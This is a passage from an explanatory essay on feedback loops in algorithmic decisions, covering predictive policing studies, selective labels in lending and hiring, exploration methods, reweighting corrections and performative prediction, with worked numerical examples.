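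Vendors objected to the study's choice of data. PredPol said that its forecasts did not use drug offences or arrests, and the makers of HunchLab, a rival product, said that theirs relied on crimes reported by victims. The study was also hypothetical, because Oakland's police had turned the software down, as Motherboard's *Minority Retort* explained. In reply to criticism of the survey estimates, the Human Rights Data Analysis Group's *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias* (2016) argued that the feedback loop did not depend on those estimates, because even perfectly representative initial data would become unrepresentative once police found extra crime in the targeted places. That argument is sound for a system that learns from crimes police discover, but it does not show how much real products rely on such data.

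A fair assessment also has to consider how police would otherwise decide where to go. In ordinary "hot spots" policing, analysts map recent crimes and send officers to the densest areas, and this can create a feedback loop too. *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (Semsar, Waters and colleagues, 2026) compared PredPol with two such maps in Baltimore, one using a month of crime data and the other a year or more. It simulated 300 days from January 2019 under eight settings, which varied the number of officers, the type of crime, and whether the data included residents' reports.

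PredPol detected the largest share of crimes on average in seven of the eight settings. In five, it also had the smallest average difference between the shares of police sent to Black and White neighbourhoods. But all the methods were prone to feedback, and Semsar and colleagues warn that PredPol's advantage might not last, because its bias generally grew faster. When bias was measured by the racial gap in police shares, however, the one-month map changed fastest in five settings.

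The bias was in a different direction than in Oakland. When the simulation used all types of crime, both PredPol and the maps tended to send more police to White neighbourhoods. So this kind of feedback loop can amplify an imbalance in a city's records, but the records determine which group it affects.

### The Los Angeles trial

A field trial lets researchers observe what officers do, which simulations have to assume. *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?* (Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler, 2018) used data from a randomised trial in three divisions of the Los Angeles Police Department between November 2011 and January 2013. Each day, officers received a map with 20 boxes, each 500 feet square, and were encouraged to patrol them when they had time to spare. The map came at random from either the PredPol algorithm or a human crime analyst, and the officers did not know which. The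 algorithm used reported burglaries, car thefts and thefts from cars.

Across the divisions as a whole, neither total arrests nor their racial make-up (*p* = 0.70) differed significantly between algorithm days and analyst days. Inside the boxes, police made 326 arrests on algorithm days and 169 on analyst days. The algorithm's boxes also had more crime, and arrests per reported crime were similar in two divisions and lower in the third. The racial make-up of arrests inside the boxes did not differ significantly either (*p* = 0.40).

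| Arrests inside the boxes, analyst → algorithm | Black | Latino | White |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foothill | 2 → 9 | 23 → 37 | 8 → 15 |
| North Hollywood | 9 → 15 | 19 → 31 | 6 → 11 |
| Southwest | 71 → 158 | 25 → 44 | 6 → 6 |

These numbers are too small to rule out a meaningful change. In Southwest, which had the most arrests, the Black share rose from 70 to 76 percent. The margin of error on that difference is about 11 percentage points, so the data are consistent with both no effect and an increase of up to 17 points. The comparison of whole divisions has far more arrests, over 5,000 in each condition, but only 6 percent of those on algorithm days happened inside the algorithm's boxes, so even a large effect inside the boxes would hardly change the share for a whole division.

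The trial was also poorly suited to detecting a feedback loop. The two types of map alternated at random in the same divisions, and the analysts could presumably consult the same crime records as the algorithm. If patrols on algorithm days distorted those records, later maps of both types would have been affected, and comparing them could have missed the distortion. Semsar and colleagues note that the trial did not examine where police would concentrate after long-term use. There was also less reason to expect the runaway loop of the urn model, because the algorithm learned from reported property crimes.

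Brantingham and colleagues also acknowledge that they had no data on stops or searches that did not lead to an arrest, and that they could not tell whether arrests were already biased under both conditions. They add that pessimism may be warranted about systems that use arrests or crimes that police have more discretion to pursue. The trial is therefore evidence that, under one set of conditions, replacing an analyst with an algorithm does not cause a large, immediate change in who gets arrested. It provides little evidence about the long-run effect of training on discovered crimes.

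In a footnote to the journal version, Brantingham and colleagues disclose that he and Mohler, two of the three researchers, were co-founders and directors of PredPol. Their financial interest in the result does not invalidate the random assignment or the published counts, but it makes independent replication more important.

A loop might be weak in practice partly because patrols sometimes produce very few arrests. Officers in a Pittsburgh experiment made only four arrests during 20,000 patrols of predicted hot spots. *Policing Chronic and Temporary Hot Spots of Violent Crime* (2020), the report on that experiment, also explains that the forecasts targeted offences whose reporting depends less on police presence than that of other crimes.

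### Crimes that victims do not report

Using only reported crimes removes the direct loop through police discoveries, but it creates another problem if victims in some places are less likely to call the police. *The effect of differential victim crime reporting on predictive policing systems* (Akpinar, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova, 2021) studied this with data from Bogotá, Colombia. A 2014 survey of about 10,000 residents asked whether they had been victims of crime that year and whether they had told the police. The share of victims who reported the crime ranged from 13 to 33 percent across the city's 19 districts.

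Akpinar and colleagues simulated six years of crimes to match the survey, then deleted the ones that victims would not have reported. They trained a model similar to PredPol's on the remaining crimes and had it choose 50 hot spots a day from a grid of one-kilometre squares. They could then compare its choices with the squares that had the most simulated crime, reported or not.

Usaquén had the highest victimisation rate, 18 percent, but the lowest reporting rate, 13 percent. The model predicted only 20.4 percent of the correct number of hot spots there. In Kennedy, where 13 percent of residents had been victims and 28 percent of victims reported the crime, it predicted 126.1 percent of the correct number. A square in Rafael Uribe Uribe, another low-reporting district, needed 2.7 times as much actual crime as one in Kennedy before the model would select it. A simpler model based on moving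 averages made similar errors.

The simulation included no feedback from patrols, so these errors came entirely from unequal reporting. The correction by Ensign and colleagues would not remove them, because it assumes that reports accurately reflect crime. Suppose two districts have equal crime, but victims report 13 percent of it in one and 28 percent in the other. A system that allocates patrols in proportion to reports will send 68 percent of patrols to the second district, even without a feedback loop.

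Akpinar and colleagues tried dividing each district's forecast by its reporting rate. This brought most districts closer to the right number of hot spots, but the model often put them in the wrong squares. The adjustment raises every forecast in a district by the same factor, although unreported crimes are not spread evenly across the district. A full correction would require reporting rates for hundreds of small areas, and few cities have reliable figures even for whole districts.

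A department also cannot assume that poor or minority neighbourhoods report a smaller share of crimes. Akpinar and colleagues cite American research in which victims reported 44 percent of assaults where both people were Black, compared with 25 to 33 percent for other racial combinations. Other studies found no consistent link between a neighbourhood's poverty and its reporting rate. *Urban Representation Learning for Identifying Potential Disparities in Crime Reporting* (2026) proposes a more modest check that compares an area's reporting profile with those of similar areas and flags unusual ones for review, without estimating how much crime is missing.

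### Predictive policing in 2026

Independent evidence about commercial forecasts has been scarce because vendors rarely release them. The Markup, a news organisation that investigates technology, notes that the study of Oakland used PredPol's algorithm but not its actual forecasts for a client. Its reporters obtained real forecasts for *Crime Prediction Software Promised to Be Free of Biases* (2021) and found that PredPol was more likely to predict crime in neighbourhoods with more Black and Latino residents, and in poorer ones. But they could not establish whether officers had followed the forecasts or whether any particular stop or arrest resulted from them. The disparity could therefore reflect differences in crime or reporting, past policing, a feedback loop, or some combination.

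The evidence that the software reduces crime is also weaker than early results suggested. The think tank R Street reviewed it in *What Works in American Policing* (July 2026). After Atlanta tried PredPol in two zones in 2013, crime there fell by 8 and 9 percent while it rose elsewhere. But more rigorous tests generally found smaller benefits, and a randomised trial of a different model in Shreveport, Louisiana, found no meaningful drop in property crime. In the Los Angeles trial, crime fell by 7.4 percent with the algorithm's maps and 3.5 percent with the analysts', but the estimates were too imprecise to show that the algorithm was better.

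Police forces have nevertheless continued to adopt AI, often for other purposes. Watford (2026), in *AI In Policing Surges While Rules And Oversight Lag Behind*, describes departments that use it to draft reports, analyse evidence and sort through body-camera footage. Some of these tools help write records that later systems may learn from.

Predictive policing also goes beyond mapping burglaries. In September 2026, the technology news site Techdirt reported on an investigation by 404 Media into predictive policing units at the US Border Patrol. According to the investigation, the units analyse Americans' financial activity and other data to choose drivers who are not suspected of any specific crime, and local police then pull them over. If such a system learned from the results of its own stops, it would be especially prone to a feedback loop, because no victim reports contraband in a car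 and the police find it only in the cars they search.

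## Lending and hiring: outcomes known only for those accepted

Lenders and employers see outcomes only for the applicants they accept, much as police find contraband only in the cars they search. In *The Selective Labels Problem*, Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues (2017) describe such data as selectively labelled, because the decision-maker's choices determine which outcomes can be observed. In their example of bail, a judge must release a defendant for the court to find out whether they will return for trial.

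Selective labels distort tests of a model as well as its training. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) cites research in which testing lending algorithms on approved borrowers systematically misstated their accuracy and fairness for all applicants. Every applicant gets a decision, so approval rates can be compared safely, but comparisons of error rates are unreliable because nobody knows which refusals were mistakes. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) calls it naive to measure disparities only among accepted people, and proposes using a second model to predict the missing outcomes. But that model also needs training data, and real outcomes are available only for accepted people.

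### Why more data of the same kind does not help

A model trained on approved loans estimates how often applicants with given features repay, among those the lender approved. The lender wants to know how often all applicants with those features would repay. In *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018) write the first quantity as P(*Y* | *X*, *D* = 1) and the second as P(*Y* | *X*), where *Y* is the outcome, *X* is the recorded features, and *D* = 1 means that the decision-maker made the choice that reveals the outcome (here, approving the loan). Training on more approved loans makes the estimate of the first quantity more precise but doesn't bring that quantity closer to the second.

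*Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) proves with a small example that retraining only on accepted cases can move a model as far from the best one as its permitted range allows. In lending terms, every applicant would repay. Nine in ten have the feature value *x* = −1 and the rest have *x* = 1. The model's score is θ*x*, where θ can be anything from 0 to some limit *B*, and the lender accepts scores of zero or more. If the lender could see everyone's outcome, the best fit would be θ = 0, and it would accept everybody. But if it starts with any θ above zero, it accepts only the applicants with *x* = 1. They all repay, so a single round of retraining pushes θ up to *B*. The lender is then refusing 90 percent of applicants, all of whom would repay, while its own records show no defaults. The model is deliberately too simple to give both groups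 a high score, so the example shows what can happen, not what usually does.

Hiring data pass through several such filters. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026), a review of AI recruitment systems, breaks the chance of a recorded success into three factors:

P(recorded hire) = P(shown to recruiter) × P(recruiter advances | shown) × P(hired | advanced).

If candidates have a 10, 30 and 20 percent chance of passing three successive stages, 0.6 percent of them are recorded as hired. If a job platform shows the recruiter an equally suitable group half as often, the rate for that group is 0.3 percent. A model trained on these records could easily rate that group as less able because of the platform's ranking. The review therefore recommends marking the outcome as missing, not as a failure, for anyone who never reached a stage.

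### A group that never gets a second chance

Suppose a lender requires an 80 percent chance of repayment. It has made only 20 loans to a certain group, and 15 were repaid, so it estimates the group's repayment rate at 75 percent and stops lending to them. The true rate is 85 percent. At that rate, there is about a one in six chance that 15 or fewer of 20 loans would be repaid, so the lender has made an ordinary sampling error.

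The lender will never find out that it underrated the group, because it makes the group no more loans. The group's record stays at 15 out of 20 however many loans the lender makes to other people. If it had overrated the group instead, it would have kept lending, seen the defaults and revised its estimate. Lenders therefore tend to correct errors in an applicant's favour, while errors against an applicant can last indefinitely. In the urn model of policing, the less favoured district usually still received some patrols, but here the lender gets no new information about the group it rejects.

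The lender could make 100 loans to the group as an experiment. The standard error of the repayment rate among them would be

√(0.85 × 0.15 / 100) ≈ 0.036,

or 3.6 percentage points, compared with 8 points for a sample of 20. On average 85 of the 100 would repay, which would bring the full record to 100 out of 120, or 83 percent. There is about a nine in ten chance that the full record would reach 80 percent and the lender would start accepting the group. The experiment would not settle the matter completely, since a margin of error of 7 points either side of 85 percent still includes 80.

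The cost depends on how much the lender earns from a repaid loan and loses on a default. If those amounts are $100 and $400, the lender breaks even when 80 percent of loans are repaid. If the old estimate of 75 percent was right, the 100 loans lose $2,500 on average. At the true rate of 85 percent, they earn $2,500 on average. If 1,000 people from the group apply every year, the lender has been giving up $25,000 a year by refusing them.

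### A bonus for uncertainty

Choosing some actions for what they will teach is called exploration. A lender could explore by approving a few refused applicants at random, but it would learn more by concentrating on the cases it knows least about. An upper-confidence-bound (UCB) rule does this by judging each option on an optimistic estimate instead of the most likely one. For a group with an observed repayment rate *p̂* from *n* loans, the rule uses

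*U* = *p̂* + α√(*p̂*(1 − *p̂*)/*n*),

where α sets how optimistic to be. With α at 1.96, the group with 15 repayments out of 20 gets 0.75 + 0.19 = 0.94, well above the 0.80 it needs, so the lender makes more loans to it. A group with the same 75 percent rate over 10,000 loans gets only 0.758 and a refusal.

The lender adds a bonus for uncertainty because it can revise its decision later. If the group's repayment rate turns out to be below 80 percent, the lender stops and has lost only the cost of the trial. If the rate turns out to be higher, the lender profits from every later loan. There is a real chance of a higher rate when only 20 loans are on record, but practically none when there are 10,000.

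The bonus shrinks as the data come in, so the rule does not guarantee that any group will keep getting loans. After the 100 extra loans, the bonus would fall from 19 points to 7. If the true rate were 75 percent and the observed rate stayed there too, the upper bound would fall below 80 percent after roughly 270 further loans, and the lender would stop, having lost about $6,700.

### Exploration in one company's hiring

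Li, Raymond and Bergman (2025), in *Hiring as Exploration*, tested this idea on 88,666 applications to a large American company between January 2016 and April 2019. The jobs were in areas such as consulting, financial analysis and data science. Recruiters rejected 95 percent of applicants based on their online applications alone, and about 90 percent of interviews still did not lead to a hire. Black and Hispanic candidates made up 13 percent of applicants but under 5 percent of hires.

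The researchers trained models to predict whether an applicant would receive and accept an offer if interviewed. The initial training used applications from 2016 and 2017. Each model then selected whom to interview from the 39,947 people who applied later, and had to select as many people as the recruiters had selected.

They treated hiring as a "contextual bandit" problem. The name comes from slot machines, or one-armed bandits: a gambler has to find the best machine while paying for every pull, and the context is whatever the gambler knows about each machine beforehand. Their exploring model scored an applicant with features *x* as

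score = predicted chance of hire + α√((*x* − *x̄*)ᵀ*V*⁻¹(*x* − *x̄*)),

where *x̄* is the average set of features and *V* measures how much the features vary in the training data, added up over everyone in it. With only one feature, the square root reduces to |*x* − *x̄*| / (*s*√*n*), where *s* is the feature's standard deviation and *n* is the number of people. An applicant gets a larger bonus for being unusual, particularly on features that rarely vary, and everyone's bonus falls as the data grow. Race, ethnicity and gender were among the features, but so were education and work history, and the model had no instruction to increase diversity.

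An updating model used the same predictions without the bonus. After every 100 applicants, the researchers retrained each model on the outcomes of the people it had selected. The 2020 working paper by Li and colleagues also included a static model, which they never retrained. The working paper used somewhat different prediction and estimation methods, so the table lists the two versions of the study separately.

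| Who chose the interviewees | Black or Hispanic (2020) | Hired (2020) | Black or Hispanic (2025) | Hired (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human recruiters | 10% | 10% | 9.4% | 10% |
| Static model | 2% | 15% | not included | not included |
| Updating model | 5% | 30% | 4.2% | 32% |
| Exploring model | 23% | 25% | 24.3% | 27% |

The "hired" columns give the hiring yield, the share of interviewees who are hired. When recruiters chose whom to interview, the company needed about 100 interviews to make ten hires. By the 2025 estimates, it would need 31 if the updating model chose and 37 if the exploring model did.

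With retraining, the updating model had twice the yield of the static one. But it gave Black and Hispanic applicants only half as many interviews as the recruiters did, while exploration more than doubled their share. In the 2025 version, the share of women rose from 34 percent to 41 percent with updating and to 38 percent with exploration.

The gain in diversity depended partly on the model knowing applicants' race. When the researchers removed race, ethnicity and gender from the inputs, the Black and Hispanic share of the exploring model's selections fell from 24 to 14 percent, still above the recruiters' level, and the yield fell slightly. The Asian share rose from 43 to 63 percent. Most applicants were Asian, so the original model had given little bonus for being Asian. Without that information, Asian applicants' less common educational and work backgrounds stood out more.

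Li and colleagues also tried a quota that made the updating model's choices match the racial mix of the applicant pool, and the estimated yield fell to about 10 percent. The quota was unusually rigid because it applied to every batch of 100 applicants. The model had to choose about one Black or Hispanic person per batch, whether that batch contained several strong candidates or none. The result is therefore little evidence of how a quota would perform if a company could meet it over a whole year.

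The study is better evidence about who gets an interview than about the long-run benefits of learning. Li and colleagues saw no clear sign that either model learned during the 16-month test. The exploring model's yield was slightly lower overall, as one would expect with exploration, but by the end the two models' yields were almost identical. The benefit of exploration was clearer in a simulation where Black applicants' chance of being hired rose steadily to 100 percent. The exploring model detected the change much sooner than the updating model, which had selected too few Black applicants for interviews to detect it. When the researchers instead simulated falling quality among minority applicants, the exploring model selected far fewer of them.

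The models predicted the company's own hiring decisions, which may be biased, rather than job performance. Only 296 of the nearly 49,000 applicants in the training period had performance ratings, too few to train on. In that small sample, applicants whom the models scored higher tended to have somewhat better ratings or more promotions, while those whom recruiters preferred tended to do worse.

### Weighting by the chance of selection

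Many of the people the models chose had never had an interview, so Li and colleagues could not simply count how many the company hired. They estimated the yield by giving more weight to interviewed people who resembled them. In general, the weight on person *i* is

*w*ᵢ = 1 / P(*D* = 1 | *x*ᵢ),

one divided by the chance that someone with those features is selected. For an algorithm that picks the same number of people as the recruiters, the estimated yield is

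E[(*m*(*x*) / *p*(*x*)) × *Y* | interviewed],

where *m*(*x*) is 1 if the algorithm would pick the applicant and 0 if not, *p*(*x*) is the chance that the recruiters would interview them, and *Y* is 1 if the company hires them.

Suppose an algorithm picks 100 physics graduates and 100 theatre graduates. The recruiters also interviewed 200 people, including only 50 of these physicists and 5 of these theatre graduates. The company hired 10 of the 50 physicists and 2 of the 5 theatre graduates. Each physicist had a 50 percent chance of an interview, so each one hired counts as 2 hires. Each theatre graduate had a 5 percent chance, so each one hired counts as 20. The estimate is 20 + 40 = 60 hires from the algorithm's 200 picks, a yield of 30 percent.

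The estimate is unstable when the chance of selection is small. If the company had hired one theatre graduate instead of two, the estimated yield would be 20 percent. If the recruiters never interviewed theatre graduates, the weight would be 1/0, which is undefined, and there would be no outcomes to weight. A larger archive would make the estimate more reliable when recruiters interview 5 percent of theatre graduates, but not when they interview none, because it would still contain no outcomes for that group.

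De-Arteaga and colleagues argue that data with selective labels often lack outcomes for some people because experts always refuse them. In New Hampshire, for example, defendants arrested for murder may be ineligible for release before trial. Software can also create this gap by itself. If a lender approves everyone who scores above a fixed cut-off and nobody below it, each applicant's chance of selection is either one or zero, so the lender lacks the variation in selection it would need to correct its data later.

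De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest treating experts' agreement as the correct answer for cases that experts almost never accept. They tested this with records from a child-abuse hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where call workers decide which reports to investigate. If the estimated chance of an investigation was below 5 percent, the researchers added the case to the training data as one where the child did not later need to be removed from home. This made little difference to overall accuracy on the real data, which contained few such cases, but it helped considerably in a partly artificial dataset where the workers' confident judgements were correct by design. The method relies on experts being right when they agree. If the lender with the unlucky group used it, every refused member would be recorded as a defaulter. The researchers acknowledge that shared prejudice could also produce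 agreement, and leave that problem to later work.

Weighting also fails if the decision-makers act on information missing from the data. If the recruiters interviewed those five theatre graduates for a talent the records don't show, the other 95 are probably weaker. Li and colleagues had good reason to think this was a minor problem at the company they studied, because the recruiters never met applicants before choosing whom to interview and generally saw no cover letters. Every applicant the models picked also had some chance of being chosen by the recruiters, and those chances did not cluster near zero.

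Li and colleagues could also test the assumption, because the company assigned applicants to recruiters at random and some recruiters were much stricter than others. If recruiters could spot hidden talent, the applicants whom strict recruiters selected should have done better in interviews, but they did not. Li and colleagues then looked at borderline applicants, who got an interview only because their recruiter was lenient. The company hired an estimated 8.5 percent of those whom the exploring model rated in the top half and 6.3 percent of the rest. The difference is in the same direction as the main results but within the margin of error.

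### Learning from lenient judges

When one judge releases people whom another would have detained, some of the missing outcomes become visible. Lakkaraju and colleagues use such differences between judges in a method they call "contraction". Suppose the most lenient judge releases 90 percent of defendants and a stricter judge with similar cases releases 80 percent. An algorithm ranks the lenient judge's released defendants by risk and, on paper, detains the riskiest until 80 percent of that judge's caseload remain free. The lenient judge released everyone in this remaining group, so their outcomes are known, and researchers can compare their failures to appear with those of the stricter judge's defendants. The comparison works even if judges use information missing from the data, but it cannot show how people whom even the lenient judge detained would have behaved if released.

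Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2024), in *Building Non-Discriminatory Algorithms in Selected Data*, estimate what would happen if a judge released everyone. They studied arraignments in New York City from November 2008 to November 2013. Courts there assigned judges almost at random among defendants arrested at the same time and place. Judges released 72 percent of defendants overall, and some released 85 percent or more. Of those released, 30 percent missed a court date or were arrested again.

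An imaginary "supremely lenient" judge who released everybody would see the misconduct rate for all defendants. That rate can be estimated by extending the trend among real judges. In an invented example, judges who release 70, 80 and 90 percent of defendants see misconduct rates of 28, 30 and 32 percent among those they release, and extending the line suggests a rate of 34 percent at full release. Arnold and colleagues used a more flexible curve. They estimated in the same way how misconduct was related to race and to each input, such as earlier convictions. These estimates were enough to fit a linear model for the whole population without guessing the outcome for any detained person.

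Correcting for the missing outcomes reduced the model's mean squared error by about 12.5 percent but hardly changed the racial disparity. The conventional model gave Black defendants risk scores 2.5 percentage points higher than it gave White defendants with the same underlying tendency to misconduct. This gap came from the model's inputs. For example, Black defendants were more likely to have a past felony conviction than White defendants who posed the same risk.

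To remove the disparity, Arnold and colleagues added a separate step before fitting the model. For each input, they estimated the average difference between Black and White defendants with equal misconduct potential and subtracted it from the Black defendants' values. This eliminated the gap in scores and kept nearly all of the accuracy, with an error still 12.1 percent lower than the conventional model's. The step also worked reasonably well when they built the model from released defendants alone. Selective labels and unequal inputs were therefore largely separate problems in this case, and a lender that corrected for selective labels could easily still have unequal inputs.

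The estimates depend on the trend continuing beyond the most lenient judges, where no data exist to check it. The researchers also counted new arrests as misconduct, and arrests partly reflect where police patrol, although the results were similar when they used only missed court dates. The adjustment uses race explicitly, and Arnold and colleagues warn that this could create legal liability in the United States even though it makes the scores more equal. Many lenders and employers could still use the basic method if they assign files to staff at random, as the company in the hiring study did.

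### Who bears the risk of exploration

Exploration means accepting people who the model predicts will do badly, and some of them will. In the example of 100 loans, about 15 borrowers would default even if the group's true repayment rate were 85 percent, and about 25 would if it were 75 percent. Those who default may be left with debts they cannot pay, and their credit scores will fall, which can affect other lenders' decisions. Because the bonus goes to people the lender has little data on, the harm may be concentrated in groups that already have poor access to credit.

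The usual reply is that refusing people harms them too. Each year that the lender turns away 100 members of the group, it denies loans to 85 who would have repaid. That harm is easy to overlook because it leaves no record. But this reply would not be a complete answer to the 15 who default, because they would be harmed to produce information that mainly benefits the lender and later applicants.

A more practical response is to limit how much exploration costs. IBM Research (2021) proposed choosing the policy that maximises

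E[Σ γᵗ*a*ₜ(*y*ₜ − *c*)],

where *a*ₜ is 1 if the lender accepts applicant *t*, *y*ₜ is 1 if that person repays, *c* is the cost of accepting someone, and γ is a number below 1 that gives later results less weight. With *c* at 0.8, a repaid loan is worth 0.2 and a default costs 0.8, the same ratio as $100 to $400. Under this rule, an experimental loan is worth making only if the expected gain on later decisions exceeds the expected loss on this one. But the sum counts only the lender's money. To protect borrowers, the lender would have to add the harm they suffer from a default, which would lead it to explore less, or to start with smaller loans.

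How strong the objection is depends on the decision. In the hiring study, exploring meant giving someone an interview, which takes some staff time and perhaps a day of the applicant's time. In a bail system, it would mean releasing defendants whom judges consider dangerous, and the people at risk would include strangers with no involvement in the process. D’Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, notes that high stakes make careful testing essential but also difficult, because people do not yet trust an unproven system with the decisions. For bail, the variation among existing judges is a much more acceptable source of evidence than a deliberate experiment.

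Where neither experiments nor lenient decision-makers are available, a lender can still train its model to account for the missing outcomes. Valdrighi and colleagues keep refused applicants in the training data and give each one a range of possible repayment rates, such as 60 to 90 percent. They then fit the model to minimize a near-worst-case estimate of its error within those ranges. They prove a limit on how far the result of each retraining can be from what complete data would have produced. The limit is proportional to the share of applicants refused multiplied by the average width of their ranges. In simulated lending, the method performed almost as well as retraining with every outcome known. Its weakness is that the lender needs a source for the ranges. A range of 0 to 100 percent is always correct but makes the limit very loose, while a narrow range based on mistaken beliefs about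 a group would build the mistake into the model.

Evidence from exploration helps only if people act on it. *Bias-Motivated Updating in an Online Labor Market* (Rackstraw, 2025) reports an experiment in which employers' responses to information about Black and White workers' productivity depended on the employers' implicit biases. A company that interviews more widely but leaves the final choice to managers with similar biases may collect the missing data and still not change whom it hires.

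## Predictions that change the people they describe

A lender's decision can change an applicant's chance of repaying. The remedies for selective labels assume that this chance is fixed and that the decision only reveals it or leaves it hidden. But a borrower who has to pay more interest is more likely to default, and a user who keeps getting poor results may leave and stop producing data. In *Performative Prediction*, Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) call a prediction "performative" when acting on it influences the outcome it predicts.

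### A forecast that raises the default rate

Suppose a lender charges more interest when it predicts more risk, and a group's default rate is 10 percent plus half the default rate the lender predicted. Groups A and B respond to interest in the same way, but the lender's first model predicts 10 percent for A and 30 percent for B, perhaps because of distorted records. The lender retrains the model every year, so each year's default rate becomes the next year's prediction.

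| Year | A: predicted → actual | B: predicted → actual | Gap in defaults |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.0% → 15.0% | 30.0% → 25.0% | 10.0 points |
| 2 | 15.0% → 17.5% | 25.0% → 22.5% | 5.0 points |
| 3 | 17.5% → 18.8% | 22.5% → 21.3% | 2.5 points |
| Eventually | 20.0% → 20.0% | 20.0% → 20.0% | 0 |

The gap halves every year, as in a shrinking loop with *k* = 0.5. Both groups end up at 20 percent, the only rate at which the prediction comes true, since 10 + ½ × 20 = 20.

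An auditor arriving at that point would find an accurate model and no disparity. But only 10 percent of borrowers would default if the lender charged everyone as though they carried no risk, so the model's predictions cause half of the defaults. Group A is also worse off, because its default rate rose from 15 to 20 percent as the gap closed.

### Stable models and optimal models

Perdomo and colleagues write θ for a model's parameters and *D*(θ) for the distribution of the data while that model is in use. In ordinary machine learning, the distribution is the same whichever model the developer picks. Here it depends on θ, and retraining follows the rule

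θₜ₊₁ = arg min E[ℓ(*Z*; θ)], with *Z* drawn from *D*(θₜ),

where *Z* is a person's features and outcome, and the loss ℓ measures the prediction error. The new model is therefore the best fit to the data that the old model produced.

A model is performatively stable if this rule returns the same model. It is performatively optimal if it minimises the performative risk,

PR(θ) = E[ℓ(*Z*; θ)], with *Z* drawn from *D*(θ),

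which is its average loss on the data that it produces itself.

The stable and optimal models can differ a great deal. In the lending example, let θ be the predicted default rate and let the loss be squared error, counting a default as 1 and a repayment as 0. The performative risk is then 0.1 + 0.3θ, which is 0.16 at the stable prediction of 20 percent and 0.10 at a prediction of zero. The optimal model therefore predicts that nobody will default. It is wrong about one borrower in ten, but it has a lower loss than the stable model because only half as many people default.

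"Optimal" refers only to prediction error, and the optimal model is not always good for the people it describes. Perdomo and colleagues give an example with a biased coin. A feature *X* is either 1 or −1, the model predicts heads with probability ½ + θ*X*, and the true probability is ½ + μ*X* + εθ*X*. The stable model has θ = μ/(1 − ε) and the optimal one has θ = μ/(1 − 2ε). With μ at 0.1 and ε at 0.2, the stable model predicts heads 62.5 percent of the time when *X* is 1, which is correct. The optimal model predicts 66.7 percent, but the true figure is 63.3. By exaggerating, it pushes the coin further from fifty-fifty, which makes the result easier to predict. If the two values of *X* were two groups of borrowers, the lender would be reducing its errors by widening the difference between the groups.

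Retraining converges to a single stable model if

ε < γ/β.

The sensitivity ε limits how far the data can shift when the model changes by one unit. The strong convexity γ is the least upward curvature of the loss around its minimum, and a higher value means the data determine the best model more sharply. The smoothness β limits how quickly the slope of the loss can change as the model or the data change. People's reaction to the model, measured by ε, must be weaker than the ratio γ/β. Each round of retraining then multiplies the distance between any two starting models by at most εβ/γ. For squared error, γ and β are equal, so ε must be below 1. The lending example has a sensitivity of 0.5, so its gap halves each round.

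Retraining can fail to converge if the loss is not strongly convex or not smooth, or if ε is too large. Fybish and Susnjak describe a modified procedure that penalises large jumps between successive models. Even when retraining converges, the result can be bad. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) gives an example that meets the condition, but in which retraining leads to the model with the highest performative risk.

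### When the gap persists

The gap between the two groups of borrowers faded because they had the same underlying risk and reacted to interest in the same way. If group B's default rate were instead 12 percent plus half the prediction, it would settle at 24 percent while group A's settled at 20. The loop would turn a two-point difference into a four-point one. A difference in how the groups react to interest has a similar effect. If group B's members had fewer savings, and their default rate were 10 percent plus 0.6 times the prediction, it would settle at 25 percent.

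A gap can also last between groups that are identical in both respects. Suppose the lender charges its standard rate when it predicts a default risk below 20 percent, and a much higher rate otherwise. In either group, 10 percent of borrowers would default at the standard rate and 30 percent at the high one. The first model's predictions of 10 percent for A and 30 percent for B then come true immediately, and retraining never changes them. The convergence condition fails here because a tiny change in the prediction, from 19.9 to 20 percent, raises defaults by 20 percentage points. The lender's records contain no sign of the problem, since nobody in group B ever gets the standard rate.

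Some predictions make themselves wrong instead. A forecast of the fastest route can send enough drivers that way to cause a traffic jam, as *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) notes. *Performative Learning Theory* (2026) gives the example of job training, which raises people's chances of finding work. Suppose an employment office offers training to groups with a predicted risk of long-term unemployment above 50 percent, and the training cuts that risk from 60 to 30 percent. A model retrained on the results predicts 30 percent, so the office withdraws the training and the risk returns to 60 percent. Each year's model is badly wrong, although the training works. Accuracy is therefore a poor guide to whether a performative prediction does harm or good.

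### Self-fulfilling beliefs about workers

Economists studied lasting gaps between identical groups long before machine learning was common in hiring. Coate and Loury (1993), in *Will Affirmative-Action Policies Eliminate Negative Stereotypes?*, describe employers who assign workers from two groups to an ordinary job or a better one. Only workers who have already invested in skills are qualified for the better job. The cost of this investment varies among workers, but its distribution is the same in both groups. Employers can see a worker's group and an imperfect test result, but not whether the worker is qualified.

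The following figures are based on one of their examples. Qualified workers pass the test 70 percent of the time, unqualified workers fail it 80 percent of the time, and all other results are unclear. An employer gains 2 by promoting a qualified worker and loses 3 by promoting an unqualified one, so it promotes anyone with at least a 60 percent chance of being qualified. The better job is worth 0.7 to a worker, and workers' costs of acquiring the skills are spread evenly between 0 and 1.

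If employers believe that 56 percent of group A is qualified, a member of A with an unclear result has a

0.56 × 0.3 / (0.56 × 0.3 + 0.44 × 0.2) = 66 percent

chance of being qualified, and gets the promotion. Investing therefore raises a worker's chance of promotion from 20 to 100 percent. That increase is worth 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56, so the 56 percent of workers with costs below 0.56 invest, and the employers turn out to be right.

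Now suppose employers believe that 49 percent of group B is qualified. The same calculation gives a member of B with an unclear result a 59 percent chance of being qualified, just under the limit, so employers promote only those who pass. Investing now raises the chance of promotion from 0 to 70 percent, which is worth 0.49, so 49 percent of the group invests and the employers' belief is again correct. They promote 65 percent of A and 34 percent of B, although the groups began with equal ability and equal costs.

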